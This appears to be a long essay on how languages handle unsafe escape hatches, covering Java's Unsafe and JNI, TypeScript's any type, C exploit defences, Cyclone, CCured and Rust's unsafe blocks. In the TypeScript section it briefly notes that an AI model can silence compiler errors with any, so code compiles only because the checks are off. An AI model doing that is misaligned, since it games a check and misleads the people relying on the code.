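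A Java program sometimes has to call C code, for instance to use an existing library or control a device. In 1997, Java 1.1 added a foreign function interface for this, the Java Native Interface (JNI). *JEP 472* (Pressler, 2023) gives examples of the harm the C code can do. In one, a C function takes a number from Java, treats it as an address and writes a 3 there. In another, C code writes to position 500 of a Java array without checking that the array is that long. Both are stray writes like the earlier one to `a[4]`, but in the memory of a program written in a safe language. The JVM can't prevent them, and it may crash at some unpredictable time after the C function has finished.

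JNI involved a separate piece of C code, but Java's other escape hatch looked like ordinary Java. In 2002 Sun added a class called `sun.misc.Unsafe` to help its own engineers write Java's standard libraries. Of its 87 operations, 79 read or write memory directly, with no check on bounds or types. Sun assumed that only its own code would call them, that this code would do thorough checks first, and that safe replacements would come later.

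Sun intended the Unsafe class for its own use, but Java had no way in 2002 to enforce that. The class blocked other code from creating an instance in the normal way, but a program could get around this through reflection, which lets Java code inspect and change objects while it runs. Library authors found that Unsafe was faster than the official alternatives and could do things those alternatives couldn't. Some copied recipes for using it from online forums.

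Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues, in *Use at Your Own Risk*, measured how widely Java libraries used Unsafe by mid-2015. They downloaded the latest version of 86,479 archives of compiled code from Maven Central, the largest public collection of Java libraries, and searched each one for calls to Unsafe. They found 48,490 uses in 817 archives, about 1% of those searched. Then they followed the dependencies, since a library that uses an unsafe library inherits the risk, and found that 21,297 archives relied on Unsafe directly or indirectly. These were a quarter of all the archives, and almost half of those that listed their dependencies.

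The figure could be too low, because the search missed programs that called Unsafe through reflection, or too high, because some of the listed dependencies were out of date or only mattered in rare configurations. But the gap between 1% and 25% is too large for these errors to explain. Direct use was more common, at 3%, among the thousand archives that others depended on most, where it could do the most harm.

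Many developers at the end of these chains did not know that their applications relied on Unsafe. In Modula-3, a safe module could not import an unsafe interface, so somebody had to label the module where the guarantee stopped. Java required no such label, so a programmer could write an application entirely in safe Java, add a popular library, and then depend on the care of people several libraries away. An example by Mastrangelo and colleagues shows how a careless caller could use Unsafe to put the number 1234567890 into a field that should hold an object reference, which the verifier exists to prevent.

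### Closing the hatch in stages

Removing Unsafe would have broken much of this software. Oracle, which had bought Sun in 2010, planned to make Java's internal classes inaccessible in Java 9, and in 2015 the plan caused an outcry. Computerworld reported that Hazelcast, whose software keeps large amounts of data in memory, feared its products would stop working. Engineers from Hazelcast and several other Java companies (Luck, Engelbert and colleagues, 2015, *What to do about sun.misc.Unsafe*) called for a plan to replace Unsafe before anyone retired it. Oracle gave way and left Unsafe open until supported alternatives existed, though it closed most of the other internal classes. Reinhold (2015) set out this approach in a talk that summer, *The Secret History and Tragic Fate of sun.misc.Unsafe*.

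Safe replacements for Java's Unsafe class took years to arrive. Java 9 added one for low-level access to ordinary Java objects in 2017, but only Java 22 added one for access to memory outside the garbage collector's control. Oracle's engineers refused to replace one use of Unsafe, reading array elements at random positions without a bounds check, because they judged the safety worth the small loss of speed.

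By then they had a general policy, which Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, call "integrity by default". Their example is a counter that moves in steps of two, so its value is always even. The value is private, meaning that only the counter's own code may change it, so a reader can confirm that it stays even by checking those few lines. But if any library in the program can reach the value through reflection, Unsafe or C, the reader has to check every line of every library.

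The policy keeps the escape hatches, but a library's author can no longer open them alone. The developer of the finished application has to allow it in the program's startup settings. Pressler and colleagues argue that this developer, not the library's author, answers to users for what the application does. They also argue that including a library doesn't amount to consent, because the developer may not know that the library uses an unsafe operation, or even that the application includes the library.

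A change of this kind goes through three stages, which Buckley (2026), in *JEP 500*, lays out. First the JVM allows the forbidden operation but prints a warning. In a later release it refuses by default, though a temporary setting can still relax this. Finally the temporary setting stops working, and only specific permissions remain. Oracle has taken one hatch through all three stages:

| Way round the rules | Warning by default | Refusal by default |
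|---|---|---|
| Reflection on Java's own internals | Java 9 | Java 16 |
| Calls to C through JNI | Java 24 | not yet |
| Unsafe's memory operations | Java 24 | not yet |
| Reflection that changes "final" fields | Java 26 | not yet |

A final field should never change once it has a value. If this were guaranteed, the JIT compiler could treat the field as a constant and produce faster code. But some library might change the field through reflection, so the compiler can't safely do this, even in programs where no library does. An escape hatch can therefore slow down programs that never use it. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) lists the new restriction on changing final fields beside older restrictions, most of which a developer can lift with a setting.

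In *JEP 498* (2024), Pressler and Buckley expected Unsafe's memory operations to start failing in "JDK 26 or later". Java 26 didn't make that change. InfoQ (2026) counted nine new features in Java 27, none of which blocks a way around Java's checks. In Oracle's draft manual for Java 28, native calls, Unsafe and changes to final fields still produce only a warning. Java's compiler has warned since 2006 that Unsafe might disappear, in a message that programmers can't turn off, but the operations still work.

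Some of the delay comes from warnings that the recipient can't act on. According to a complaint in OpenJDK's bug tracker, a library that manages its own memory outside the garbage collector has no replacement for Unsafe before Java 22. If the library has to run on older versions, its author must either keep two versions of the code or let users see the warning. Bazel's developers set one component of the build tool to allow Unsafe without a warning, then had to undo the change because it broke their tests.

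Rémi Forax, a French computer scientist, raised a broader objection to the restrictions on native calls in an exchange with Pressler (2023), in *JEP draft*. He argued that many widely used libraries call C, so a great many applications do so through them, and that those applications are not unsafe. If he is right about the numbers, most developers will have to add the permission, and many will choose the broad version that covers all the ordinary libraries at once. A reviewer can learn very little from a permission that almost everyone grants. The restrictions may still reduce native calls, because maintainers have a reason to stop using them if their library's users keep seeing warnings.

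### TypeScript and the `any` type

JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, also dates from 1995. It is memory-safe, but it does very little type checking. If a program reads a property that doesn't exist on an object, JavaScript returns the special value `undefined` and keeps running, so the failure often appears in a different part of the code. This was tolerable in short scripts, but by 2010 companies were writing JavaScript programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, and they could not switch languages because browsers ran nothing else.

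In 2012 Microsoft released TypeScript, which is JavaScript with optional type annotations. A programmer can declare that a function takes a number and returns a string, and the compiler reports code that doesn't match. It then removes the annotations and produces ordinary JavaScript. Nothing checks the types while the program runs, so they don't slow it down or change what it does.

TypeScript's `any` type turns off type checking for a value. A program may perform any operation on that value and pass it to code that expects a different type. In the compiler's looser settings, a value also gets this type when the programmer hasn't declared a type and the compiler can't infer one. A team with a large JavaScript program could therefore rename its files as TypeScript, accept `any` nearly everywhere, and tighten the types over several years.

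Other holes are there even if nobody writes `any`. The earlier Java example has a close equivalent:

```typescript
const names: string[] = ["Ann"];
const things: (string | number)[] = names;
things[0] = 42;
names[0].toUpperCase();
```

TypeScript accepts this too. The third line raises an error in Java, but in TypeScript it puts 42 into the list of names, and the program fails on the next line, when it tries to convert the number to capitals. In a large program, the failure may occur in a different file from the line that caused it. TypeScript also doesn't check the type of data from outside the program, such as a message from a server. The programmer states the type, and the compiler accepts it. The compiler also accepts the types stated for most older JavaScript libraries without checking them against the code. Volunteers have often written these types by hand in separate files.

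All of this was deliberate. TypeScript's published design goals include finding constructs that are likely to be errors and adding no run-time overhead. Its non-goals include a sound type system, because the designers wanted to balance correctness with productivity instead. Milner's checker guaranteed that no accepted program would go wrong in certain ways, but TypeScript's provides no such guarantee for any class of error.

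TypeScript does find bugs. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) studied 400 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in public JavaScript projects. They went back to the code as it was just before each fix, added type annotations around the fault, and checked whether the compiler would have complained. TypeScript and Flow, a rival checker from Facebook that aimed to be closer to sound, each caught 15% of the bugs, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. That figure may overstate the benefit in everyday use, because the researchers knew where each bug was and a programmer wouldn't. It may also understate the benefit, because the sample included only bugs that had survived the developers' own testing. Types would also catch many mistakes minutes after someone makes them, and those never reach a public bug list. Most of the other 85% arose because the programmer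 had misunderstood what the program should do, and no type checker of this kind, sound or not, would have found them.

### The price of soundness

Microsoft might have been able to make optional types sound through gradual typing, which researchers had been working on. Gradual typing lets typed and untyped code share one program, and the running program checks each value that passes from untyped to typed code. Checking a number takes almost no time, but a long list takes longer because every element needs a check. A function can't be checked on arrival because its return values aren't known until it runs, so the language puts a wrapper round it that checks each later call. A function that passes repeatedly between typed and untyped code can collect several wrappers.

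Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues (2016), in *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, measured the effect in Typed Racket, a mature language of this kind. Earlier studies had usually compared the fully untyped version of a program with the fully typed one, but a team that adds types gradually spends most of its time working with partly typed versions. A program with *n* modules has 2<sup>n</sup> possible mixtures of typed and untyped modules, so one with 13 modules has 8,192. The researchers measured these mixtures for a dozen programs. Some mixtures ran more than a hundred times slower than the untyped original, even when the fully typed version ran about as fast as the original. Adding types to one more module could therefore make a program too slow to use.

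"Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?" concluded that it was, given the technology of the time. That proved too pessimistic a year later, when Bauman and colleagues ran the same programs with an experimental JIT compiler and removed more than 90% of the added running time in typical cases. JIT compilation had made Java's checks practical in much the same way. But in 2012 Microsoft had no such compiler to rely on, and it didn't control the browsers in which the programs would run. Leaving out the run-time checks was therefore reasonable, and it meant that nobody could object to TypeScript on grounds of speed.

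TypeScript's optional, unsound checks helped it succeed because they made it compatible with existing JavaScript. A strict checker would have rejected much of the JavaScript that people already had. TypeScript programs could also use existing JavaScript libraries from the first day, and in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey, libraries and existing code were the two strongest influences on the choice of a language. Google's Dart shows that optional, unsound types were not enough by themselves. Dart had them when it appeared in 2011, but it was a new language, and Google hoped that browsers would run it directly. Other browser makers weren't interested, and in 2015 Google gave up the plan even for its own browser.

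TypeScript's gaps were also tolerable because the JavaScript engine still enforces memory safety when the compiler misses a wrong type. The usual result is an error message or a wrong value on the screen, and an attacker doesn't gain control of the machine. A filter on an AI agent's actions may have no second safeguard behind it, so if it wrongly allows an email to a stranger, nothing else stops the email from being sent. An imperfect check on an agent is much easier to justify when the agent also lacks permission to do the worst things.

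### TypeScript in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, ahead of Python and JavaScript. GitHub's *Octoverse* report for that year counted over 2.6 million people contributing TypeScript code each month, about two thirds more than a year earlier. According to GitHub, TypeScript grew because popular tools for building websites now create new projects in it by default, and because AI models write a growing share of code, and types provide a quick check on it.

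The two causes are hard to separate, because a person who asks an AI model for a new website will often get one of those tools and its default language. Still, the second explanation makes sense. Hoare's customers were content with bounds checks but asked him to drop compulsory declarations, which they had to type themselves. That objection largely disappears when a model writes the declarations, and the model can also use the compiler's error messages to correct its own code. But a model can suppress an error with `any` as easily as a tired programmer can, so code may compile without errors only because someone has turned off the checks.

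Programmers can still skip the checks entirely. Since 2025, Node.js, the usual system for running JavaScript on servers, has been able to run many TypeScript files directly by deleting the type notes without checking them. But Microsoft has made TypeScript's defaults stricter. TypeScript 6.0, released in 2026, turns on a group of rules that had been optional since 2017. A value without a type note no longer silently becomes `any`, though programmers can still write `any` on purpose.

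## 1996 to 2015: C code stays and is defended after the fact

Programmers kept using C and C++ for operating systems, browsers and language runtimes such as the JVM long after checked languages had become common in applications. In the 2005 talk *A Type-Safe Dialect of C*, Morrisett, who had helped design a replacement for C, called it "a terrible language" and then pointed out that almost every critical system used it.

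C stayed in use partly because so much code already depended on it. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against memory errors, considered it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safe languages. Operating systems also still needed the low-level control for which Ritchie's group had designed C. Jim, Morrisett and colleagues (2002) observed in *Cyclone* that Java, ML and Lisp did not let programmers decide how data was laid out in memory or when that memory was freed. Language runtimes need the same control because a garbage collector manages raw memory for other programs.

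Better training would not have solved the problem either. The standard loop over an array in C ends with a pointer just past the last element. This is legal as long as the program never reads or writes through that pointer, so even after an ordinary loop, a single mistaken access causes a memory error. Compiler and operating system makers therefore accepted that the errors would remain and tried to make them harder to exploit.

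### Four defences

A stack canary protects a function's return address, which the Morris worm had overwritten. The canary is a random value. The compiler adds code that places it between the function's local arrays and return address, then checks it before the function returns. An overflow that runs from an array up to the return address changes the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998) added this to a C compiler in *StackGuard*. Programs needed no changes to their source code and still worked with existing libraries. Wagle and Cowan (2003), in a later paper on StackGuard, reported that it had protected entire Linux distributions since 1998 with very little slowdown.

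The abstract of *StackGuard* describes a technique that "virtually eliminates" buffer overflow vulnerabilities. Newsham (1997) had already objected on the security mailing list Bugtraq that it protected only the return address. Cowan (1997) agreed later the same day, but said it stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain. Another participant, Steve Bellovin, recalled an early version of Unix that stored the variable showing whether a user had logged in next to an input array. An overflow there could do harm without reaching a return address, so a canary would not have helped.

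Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as if it were code. Each page, a block of memory with its own permissions, can hold either data that the program may change or instructions that it may run, but not both. Lecture slides from the University of Washington date the first patch of this kind for the Linux stack to 1997. Processors later supported the rule directly, which let programs use it with almost no slowdown. CSET names the lack of separation between code and data as a root of memory errors, and the rule restores some of that separation. But the program's own instructions have to stay executable, and an attacker who controls the order in which they run can misuse them. Browsers also can't apply the rule everywhere, because their JIT compilers write new instructions and then run them.

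Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know where to redirect the program. This only works while the addresses stay secret, and a memory error that lets the attacker read memory as well as change it can reveal them. Browsers and PDF viewers were particularly exposed because they run scripts supplied by outsiders. On 32-bit computers, there were also so few possible addresses that attackers could guess them.

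Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that the source code allows a destination before the program jumps to an address stored in memory. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and Erlingsson, 2005) argued that CFI could be practical and still have formal guarantees, even against powerful attackers. However, a compiler can only approximate the allowed destinations. The first implementation used a single list of every function that the program might call through a stored address, so a corrupted address could still lead to the wrong function.

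All four leave ordinary data exposed. In an example from Szekeres and colleagues, a program uses a true-or-false variable to record whether the user is an administrator. If an overflow changes that variable, the program can treat an ordinary user as an administrator while still following a path that its source code allows. Elliott, Ruef and colleagues cite Heartbleed in *Checked C* (2018) as a real attack that did not change the program's path. Heartbleed was a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let strangers read parts of a server's memory.

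### What decided adoption

Szekeres and colleagues divided attacks into steps and classified each defence by the step it blocks. First, a pointer goes out of bounds or outlives its object. The program then reads or writes through that pointer, and the damage later affects a jump or a decision. Full memory safety blocks the attack at the first step, whatever the attacker's goal. Canaries and CFI act near the end, when the program is about to jump to a corrupted address, so they miss attacks that never corrupt one.

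The survey also compared the overhead of different defences, three of which check memory accesses themselves. Baggy Bounds Checking pads every object to a size that makes its bounds quick to look up, but misses overflows inside a single object. SoftBound records the bounds of every pointer in a separate table. CETS checks that the object is still in use, and combining it with SoftBound gives C complete memory safety. The comparison also included a shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each return address.

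| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013 | Compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | yes | JIT compilers |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | yes | none |
| ASLR | 0% | 0% | yes | needs movable code |
| Full ASLR on 32-bit computers | 10% | 26% | no | needs movable code |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | no | error handling |
| CFI | 16% | 45% | no | existing libraries |
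| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | no | none |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | no | existing libraries |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | no | existing libraries |

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that a defence rarely comes into wide use if it slows programs by more than about 10%. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences supported that figure. Even 5% may be too generous, because every widely used defence in the table had an average slowdown of about zero. The developers of each tool took their own measurements, using different computers and test programs, so small differences between rows mean little. ASLR is the clearest case, since the technique is the same in both rows. Linux distributions used it where it didn't slow programs down, but most randomised only the libraries where full randomisation caused a 10% slowdown.

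This limit seems strict compared with the slowdown that Java programmers accepted. They probably accepted more because a Java program was usually new, so its users had no unchecked version to compare it with. Users of a C program already had the faster version and would notice if checks slowed it down.

To be practical, a defence had to be compatible with existing code as well as fast. It had to work without manual changes to the source code, because industry experts thought even small annotations were too much work across a large program. It also had to work with old libraries that nobody had recompiled, let programmers compile each library separately, and never stop a program that was working correctly. Poor speed or poor compatibility alone seems to have been enough to prevent adoption. Baggy Bounds Checking had no listed compatibility problem but was slow, while the survey attributes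 the failure to adopt CFI mainly to compatibility. CFI did come into use later, and *Achieving Safety Incrementally with Checked C* (Ruef, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the deployed defences.

### Cyclone and CCured

Cyclone, from AT&T and Cornell, was one of two research projects that aimed for complete memory safety while keeping as much of C as possible. It was a new dialect in which programmers marked a pointer with `?` instead of C's `*` if they wanted to do arithmetic on it. The compiler stored the array's bounds with the address, which made a "fat" pointer three times the usual size, and checked each use against those bounds. To prevent temporal errors, the compiler tracked which region of memory each pointer led to and rejected programs that could use a pointer after its region was freed. C's `free`, which releases a single object, did nothing in Cyclone, so programmers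 freed whole regions at once or used a garbage collector.

Jim and colleagues converted 12 C programs totaling 18,627 lines and had to change 1,452 of those lines, or 8%. Nearly a third of the changes only replaced `*` with `?`. Most of the web programs ran about as fast as before, but one program that did heavy calculation took almost three times as long, and some extreme tests took six times as long. With bounds checks switched off, that program still took about two and a half times as long, so most of its slowdown had other causes, probably the fat pointers and the garbage collector.

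The conversion also exposed out-of-bounds accesses in three of the 12 programs. One was in a small web server, in the code meant to keep strangers from reading its password file.

Cyclone's designers learned how much small incompatibilities with C matter. In C, a `switch` statement runs on from one case into the next unless the programmer writes `break`, and programmers often forget to. Cyclone at first reversed this rule, but anyone converting a C program then had to check every `switch` for places where the old behaviour was intentional, so the designers restored C's rule.

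CCured, from Berkeley, left C almost unchanged. It analysed a whole program, worked out which pointers it could prove safe, and added run-time checks for the others. This took much less manual work than Cyclone. *CCured in the Real World* (Condit, Harren and colleagues, 2003) describes converting sendmail, the mail program whose debugging feature the Morris worm had exploited, with about 200 changes to its 105,000 lines. Standard test programs ran 7 to 56% slower. A file server showed no measurable slowdown, sendmail took 46% longer, and bind, which looks up internet addresses, took up to 81% longer. The researchers also converted OpenSSL, 11 years before Heartbleed. Such checks would have stopped the program when the Heartbleed bug made it read beyond its buffer.

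CCured also let programmers bypass some of its checks. The bind code converts values from one type to another in about 82,000 places, and CCured could not verify 380 of these conversions. Condit and colleagues told it to trust those 380, calling this "a controlled loss of soundness", and advised anyone reviewing bind's security to start there.

Neither system spread. Both changed how pointers were represented in memory, so a converted program could not pass its data directly to an old library. CCured's developers wrote adapters for about 100 standard functions, and one function in the file server needed a 70-line adapter. They also devised a way to store the bounds separately, which added little overhead to most programs but slowed one by 58%. Ruef and colleagues still judged CCured impractical for programs that depended on existing libraries. Elliott and colleagues wrote that a single construct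 CCured couldn't handle might prevent a whole program from compiling, and that Cyclone rejected many idioms common in older C code.

These critics had a reason to stress the older systems' faults, because they were promoting their own successor, Checked C, which keeps ordinary pointers and lets a team convert a program piece by piece. But one of them, Michael Hicks, had worked on Cyclone. Szekeres and colleagues, who had no rival dialect, also thought both systems impractical for large programs because of the annotations and the changed pointers.

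Speed can't be the whole explanation. The safe versions of Cyclone's web server and CCured's file server ran at almost full speed, and strangers could attack these programs, yet the safe versions did not catch on. Lack of support was probably another obstacle. According to Cyclone's website, the research project is over, its developers have moved on, and the code needs some work before it will build on a 64-bit computer. A company that had converted its software would have had to maintain the compiler too. *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone*, a retrospective, reports that the language had almost no users, though several of its ideas went into Rust.

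By 2013, low-overhead partial defences were in use nearly everywhere, but complete memory safety for C was still very rare. Besides overhead, the two differed in who had to do the work. One compiler or operating-system team could add canaries or ASLR to thousands of programs, much as an AI developer can apply safety training once for every product that uses a model. Cyclone and CCured required work from the owners of each program.

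### What the partial defences achieved

The partial defences did make attacks harder, as Szekeres and colleagues concede, although they also showed that attackers could defeat every defence then in use. They list six attacks from 2011 and 2012 that got past both non-executable memory and ASLR. Each had to discover secret addresses before it could take control, which the Morris worm had not needed to do. A canary also turns a possible takeover into a crash, which is usually less harmful and gives the developer a fault to investigate.

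Programmers kept making these errors. Elliott and colleagues report that buffer overruns made up between 9.7% and 18.4% of the flaws in the US national vulnerability database from 2012 to 2018, with the highest numbers in 2017. These figures are counts of flaws, not successful attacks, so they don't measure how many attacks the defences prevented. Ruef and colleagues describe an escalating series of measures and counter-measures, in which determined attackers could still win. An extra obstacle does more to stop someone who copies a published attack than someone with the time and skill to develop a new one.

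A defence that was too slow or awkward in software can become acceptable once the processor does the work, even if nobody has become more willing to give up speed or convenience for safety. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect new hardware features, but Intel and AMD have since built shadow stacks into their processors. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) investigates whether canaries still add anything on such machines, starting from the hypothesis that canaries and shadow stacks now give similar protection against an overflow that runs continuously along the stack. Other partial defences still catch faults in C and C++ code, including Android's hardened memory allocator and newer bounds checks with lower overhead.

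## 2006 to 2020: Rust, unsafe blocks and calls into C

Before Rust, memory safety nearly always came with a garbage collector, which needs extra memory to run quickly. That was a sound reason to write operating systems and browser engines in C or C++. Graydon Hoare (not the Hoare of the ALGOL compiler), a programmer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, began Rust in 2006 as a personal project. Mozilla later sponsored it, and version 1.0 appeared in May 2015. Rust's compiler works out before the program runs when each piece of memory can be freed, so the program needs no garbage collector.

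### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

In Rust, exactly one variable owns each piece of memory. The compiler inserts an instruction to free the memory at the end of the variable's block of code. If a program passes a list to a function, ownership of the list moves to the function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Two parts of a program therefore can't both free the same memory, and neither can use it after the other has freed it.

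Programming would be tedious if every function had to take ownership of a value and then hand it back. Code can instead borrow a value through a reference. Each reference has a lifetime, which runs from its creation to its last use and which the compiler can usually infer. While a value is on loan, the program may have any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but never both. The program below, adapted from *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, breaks that rule:

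```rust
let mut v = vec![10, 11];
let second = &mut v[1];
v.push(12);
*second = 99;
```

The first line creates a vector, an array that can grow. The second line borrows the vector's second element for writing, the third adds an element, and the fourth writes through the borrowed reference. A vector keeps its elements in one block of memory. If the block is full when the program adds an element, the vector copies them to a larger block and frees the old one. `second` would then point to freed memory, and the last line would overwrite whatever the program had put there since. The equivalent C++ program compiles.

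Rust's compiler rejects the program with the message "cannot borrow `v` as mutable more than once at a time". The loan to `second` lasts from the second line to the fourth, and adding an element on the third line also requires permission to change the vector. Swapping the last two lines ends the loan before the vector grows, so the compiler accepts the program. It rejects the original order even if the block has room for a third element, because it doesn't analyse how full the block will be.

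Java programs have a milder version of this problem. A loop that changes the list it is working through can't corrupt memory, but it may stop with an exception at run time. Java also doesn't let a program hold a reference to one element inside an array of numbers. If the elements need references, each has to be a separate object, which makes the program slower and gives the programmer less control over how the data is laid out. Rust allows such references and checks them before the program runs. The same rule prevents data races in Rust, because two parts of a program can't have access to a value at the same time if one of them can change it. Java and Go, another memory-safe language, permit data races.

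The checks on ownership and borrowing add no running time, although Rust still checks most array indexes during the run. They do make more work for the programmer. Some ordinary designs break the borrowing rule, such as a list in which every element points to both of its neighbours, because two references lead to each element. The programmer has to redesign the data or use a library that has solved the problem. Rust still came first among the "most loved" languages in Stack Overflow's yearly survey five times in a row, which is surprising given that Hoare's ALGOL customers had minded extra work for themselves more than extra work for the machine. But the ranking covers only people who were using a language and wanted to continue, so it leaves out anyone who had given up on Rust.

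Most of these ideas already existed in research languages. Borrowing draws on earlier work on memory regions, including Cyclone's. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation of why no earlier language of this kind came into general use. No checker can automatically approve every safe trick that low-level programmers rely on, so earlier designs either forbade too many of those tricks or had such elaborate types that programmers had to write proofs to satisfy the compiler. Rust has a simple rule that forbids many of these tricks, but it lets libraries bypass the rule.

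### What an unsafe block permits

Programmers can get around some of the compiler's restrictions with an unsafe block, which allows five additional operations, according to the official Rust book. They can follow a raw pointer, which is an address the compiler doesn't track, and call functions marked unsafe, including C functions. They can also use a global variable that can change, read a field of a union (memory that can hold one of several types), and implement an unsafe trait. An unsafe trait is a promise about a type that the compiler can't verify, such as that a program can safely pass its values between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time).

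All the other checks remain on inside an unsafe block. The compiler still checks ordinary references against the borrowing rule, checks types, and inserts bounds checks for ordinary array access. It also warns the programmer if a block contains nothing that needs the unsafe label. But in an interview study of 26 developers who had worked with unsafe code, ten thought that an unsafe block turns off all of Rust's compile-time safety checks.

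*Safe Systems Programming in Rust* compares Rust's use of unsafe blocks with two alternatives. Rust's designers could have built types such as the vector into the language, as Python does with its lists. But Python's lists are C code inside the Python runtime, so they are no safer than a Rust vector that uses unsafe blocks. Programmers also can't easily make their own variants of built-in types, as they can with Rust's library types. Firefox, for instance, uses a leaner version of one of Rust's standard types for sharing data. The designers could also have made the type system strong enough to verify the code in unsafe blocks, but then programmers would have needed a theorem prover and the training to use it.

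### A safe function with unsafe code inside

Suppose a program needs a writable reference to each half of an array so that it can sort both halves at the same time. This is memory-safe because the halves don't overlap, but the compiler treats both references as loans of the whole array and rejects the second one. *Borrow splitting*, part of Rust's official guide to unsafe code, explains that the compiler can't work out in general which parts of a data structure are separate.

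The standard library solves this with a function called `split_at_mut`. The version below follows a simplified one in the Rust book, which a reader quotes in the forum thread *Safe function wrapping unsafe code*:

```rust
fn split_at_mut(row: &mut [i32], mid: usize)
    -> (&mut [i32], &mut [i32]) {
    let len = row.len();
    let start = row.as_mut_ptr();
    assert!(mid <= len);
    unsafe {
        let first = slice::from_raw_parts_mut(start, mid);
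        let second = slice::from_raw_parts_mut(start.add(mid), len - mid);
        (first, second)
    }
}
```

The function takes a writable slice (a reference to a row of values, together with its length) and a position, `mid`, to split it at. It finds the address of the first element and stops the program if `mid` is past the end. Then it builds two new slices from raw addresses. The first starts at the beginning and has `mid` elements, and the second starts `mid` places later and has the rest. Ordinary safe code can call the function.

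The compiler can't check calls to `from_raw_parts_mut`, which turns an address and a length into a slice, so the author must ensure that each new slice covers only valid memory of the right type from the original array, and that the two slices share no elements. The compiler still prevents the caller from using the original array until the caller has finished with both halves, because the function's first line declares them as loans from `row`.

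Now suppose the author had carelessly written `len` instead of `len - mid` for the second slice. A caller splits a four-element array in the middle and gets a second half that has two elements but claims four:

```rust
let mut a = [1, 2, 3, 4];
let (left, right) = split_at_mut(&mut a, 2);
right[2] = 99;
```

On the last line, Rust's bounds check compares 2 with the length of `right`, which is supposedly 4, and allows the write. Position 2 of the second half is position 4 of the original array, so the program writes to a fifth place in a four-place array, as the C program did earlier. The caller has written no unsafe code, and nothing in the caller's program looks suspicious.

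A mistake in the other length would make the halves overlap. Two threads could then change the same element at once, which is a data race. Overlap can also do harm without threads, because the compiler relies on the borrowing rule when it optimises. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a raw pointer and an owned value wrongly refer to the same number. The program checks that the number is 0, writes 42 through the pointer, and then frees the memory by hand only if the number is not 42, which as written never happens. But the compiler assumes that the pointer can't affect the owned value, so it treats the number as still 0 and produces a program that always frees the memory. The owner later frees it again. The compiler deleted the bounds test in Svoboda's C example for the same reason.

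An unsafe function can have many requirements. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Is UNSAFE an Achilles' Heel?*, read the documentation of 416 unsafe functions in Rust's standard library and sorted their requirements into 19 kinds. Twelve must hold when the program calls the function, for example that an address points to allocated memory. The other seven concern what the program does afterwards, for example that it never frees the same value twice. Eight of the 19 kinds apply to a single function, `from_raw_parts_mut`. The documentation described similar dangers in different ways, and one function's warning was missing from the section where programmers would look for it.

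One of the eight is alignment. A function in an encryption library called crypto2 used `from_raw_parts_mut` to treat an array of bytes as an array of four-byte numbers. These numbers must start at an address divisible by four, but an array of bytes can start at any address. The function didn't check the address, so a caller could trigger undefined behaviour by passing an ordinary array.

### The module as the unit of review

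*The scope of unsafe* (2016) points out that a bug outside any unsafe block can crash a Rust program. People used to say online that the bug had to be in an unsafe block, and the paper notes that even some academic researchers had believed this. For example, `split_at_mut`, which divides a slice in two at index `mid`, checks `mid` against `len` outside its unsafe block. If someone deletes that check, which is safe code, an optimised program can receive a first half with a stated length of six from a four-element array.

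Rust's *Working with Unsafe* gives the example of a vector, which records how many elements its block of memory can hold. The vector's unsafe code relies on that number, so a function that adds one to it without enlarging the block lets the vector write past its memory, even though the function contains only safe Rust. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, uses the same example in its guide to secure Rust.

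The damage is limited because the number is private, so only code in the same module, the unit in which Rust groups related code, can change it. To check that vectors are safe, a reviewer has to read the whole module, but not the programs that use it. Rust's unsafe label covers less code than Modula-3's, which covered an entire module, but about as much code needs review. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust also draw the boundary at the module. They let programmers break most of their rules for a good reason, but never the rule that a function which looks safe must be safe for every caller. If an author can't guarantee that, they have to label the function unsafe and explain what the caller must do.

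### What RustBelt proves

Until 2018 nobody had proved that safe code and correctly wrapped unsafe code could be combined without breaking Rust's safety guarantee. The usual proof that a language is safe starts from a fixed set of typing rules and shows that any program that follows them is safe. A program with an unsafe block doesn't follow the rules, so the proof doesn't cover it. Almost every useful Rust program depends on unsafe blocks, if only in the standard library.

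Jung and colleagues therefore returned to Milner's older approach of giving each type a meaning. In RustBelt, a function's type is a contract about its behaviour. If the inputs satisfy their types, the outputs must satisfy theirs, however the function is implemented. For `split_at_mut`, the contract would require two valid slices that don't overlap for every acceptable input, and the version with the wrong length would break it.

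The proof has three parts:

1. Any code that passes the checker and contains no unsafe operations automatically satisfies its contract.
2. A complete program that satisfies its contract never runs into undefined behaviour.
3. For each library with unsafe code inside, someone has to prove separately that the library satisfies its contract.

Together, the three parts show that a program is safe if all its unsafe code is in libraries that have passed the third part. The first two parts have been verified by Coq, a proof-checking program, and don't need to be repeated. The third part requires a new proof for each new library. The researchers completed this proof for about ten standard components, including the ones that let threads share data, and found a previously unknown fault in Rust in the process.

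RustBelt covers a small language modelled on Rust. It leaves out traits, whose complicated rules have themselves caused faults, and it first used a simplified model of how threads share memory, which later work made more realistic. The proofs apply to translated versions of the libraries, not the code that programmers run. They also don't cover the compiler, where researchers have since found faults.

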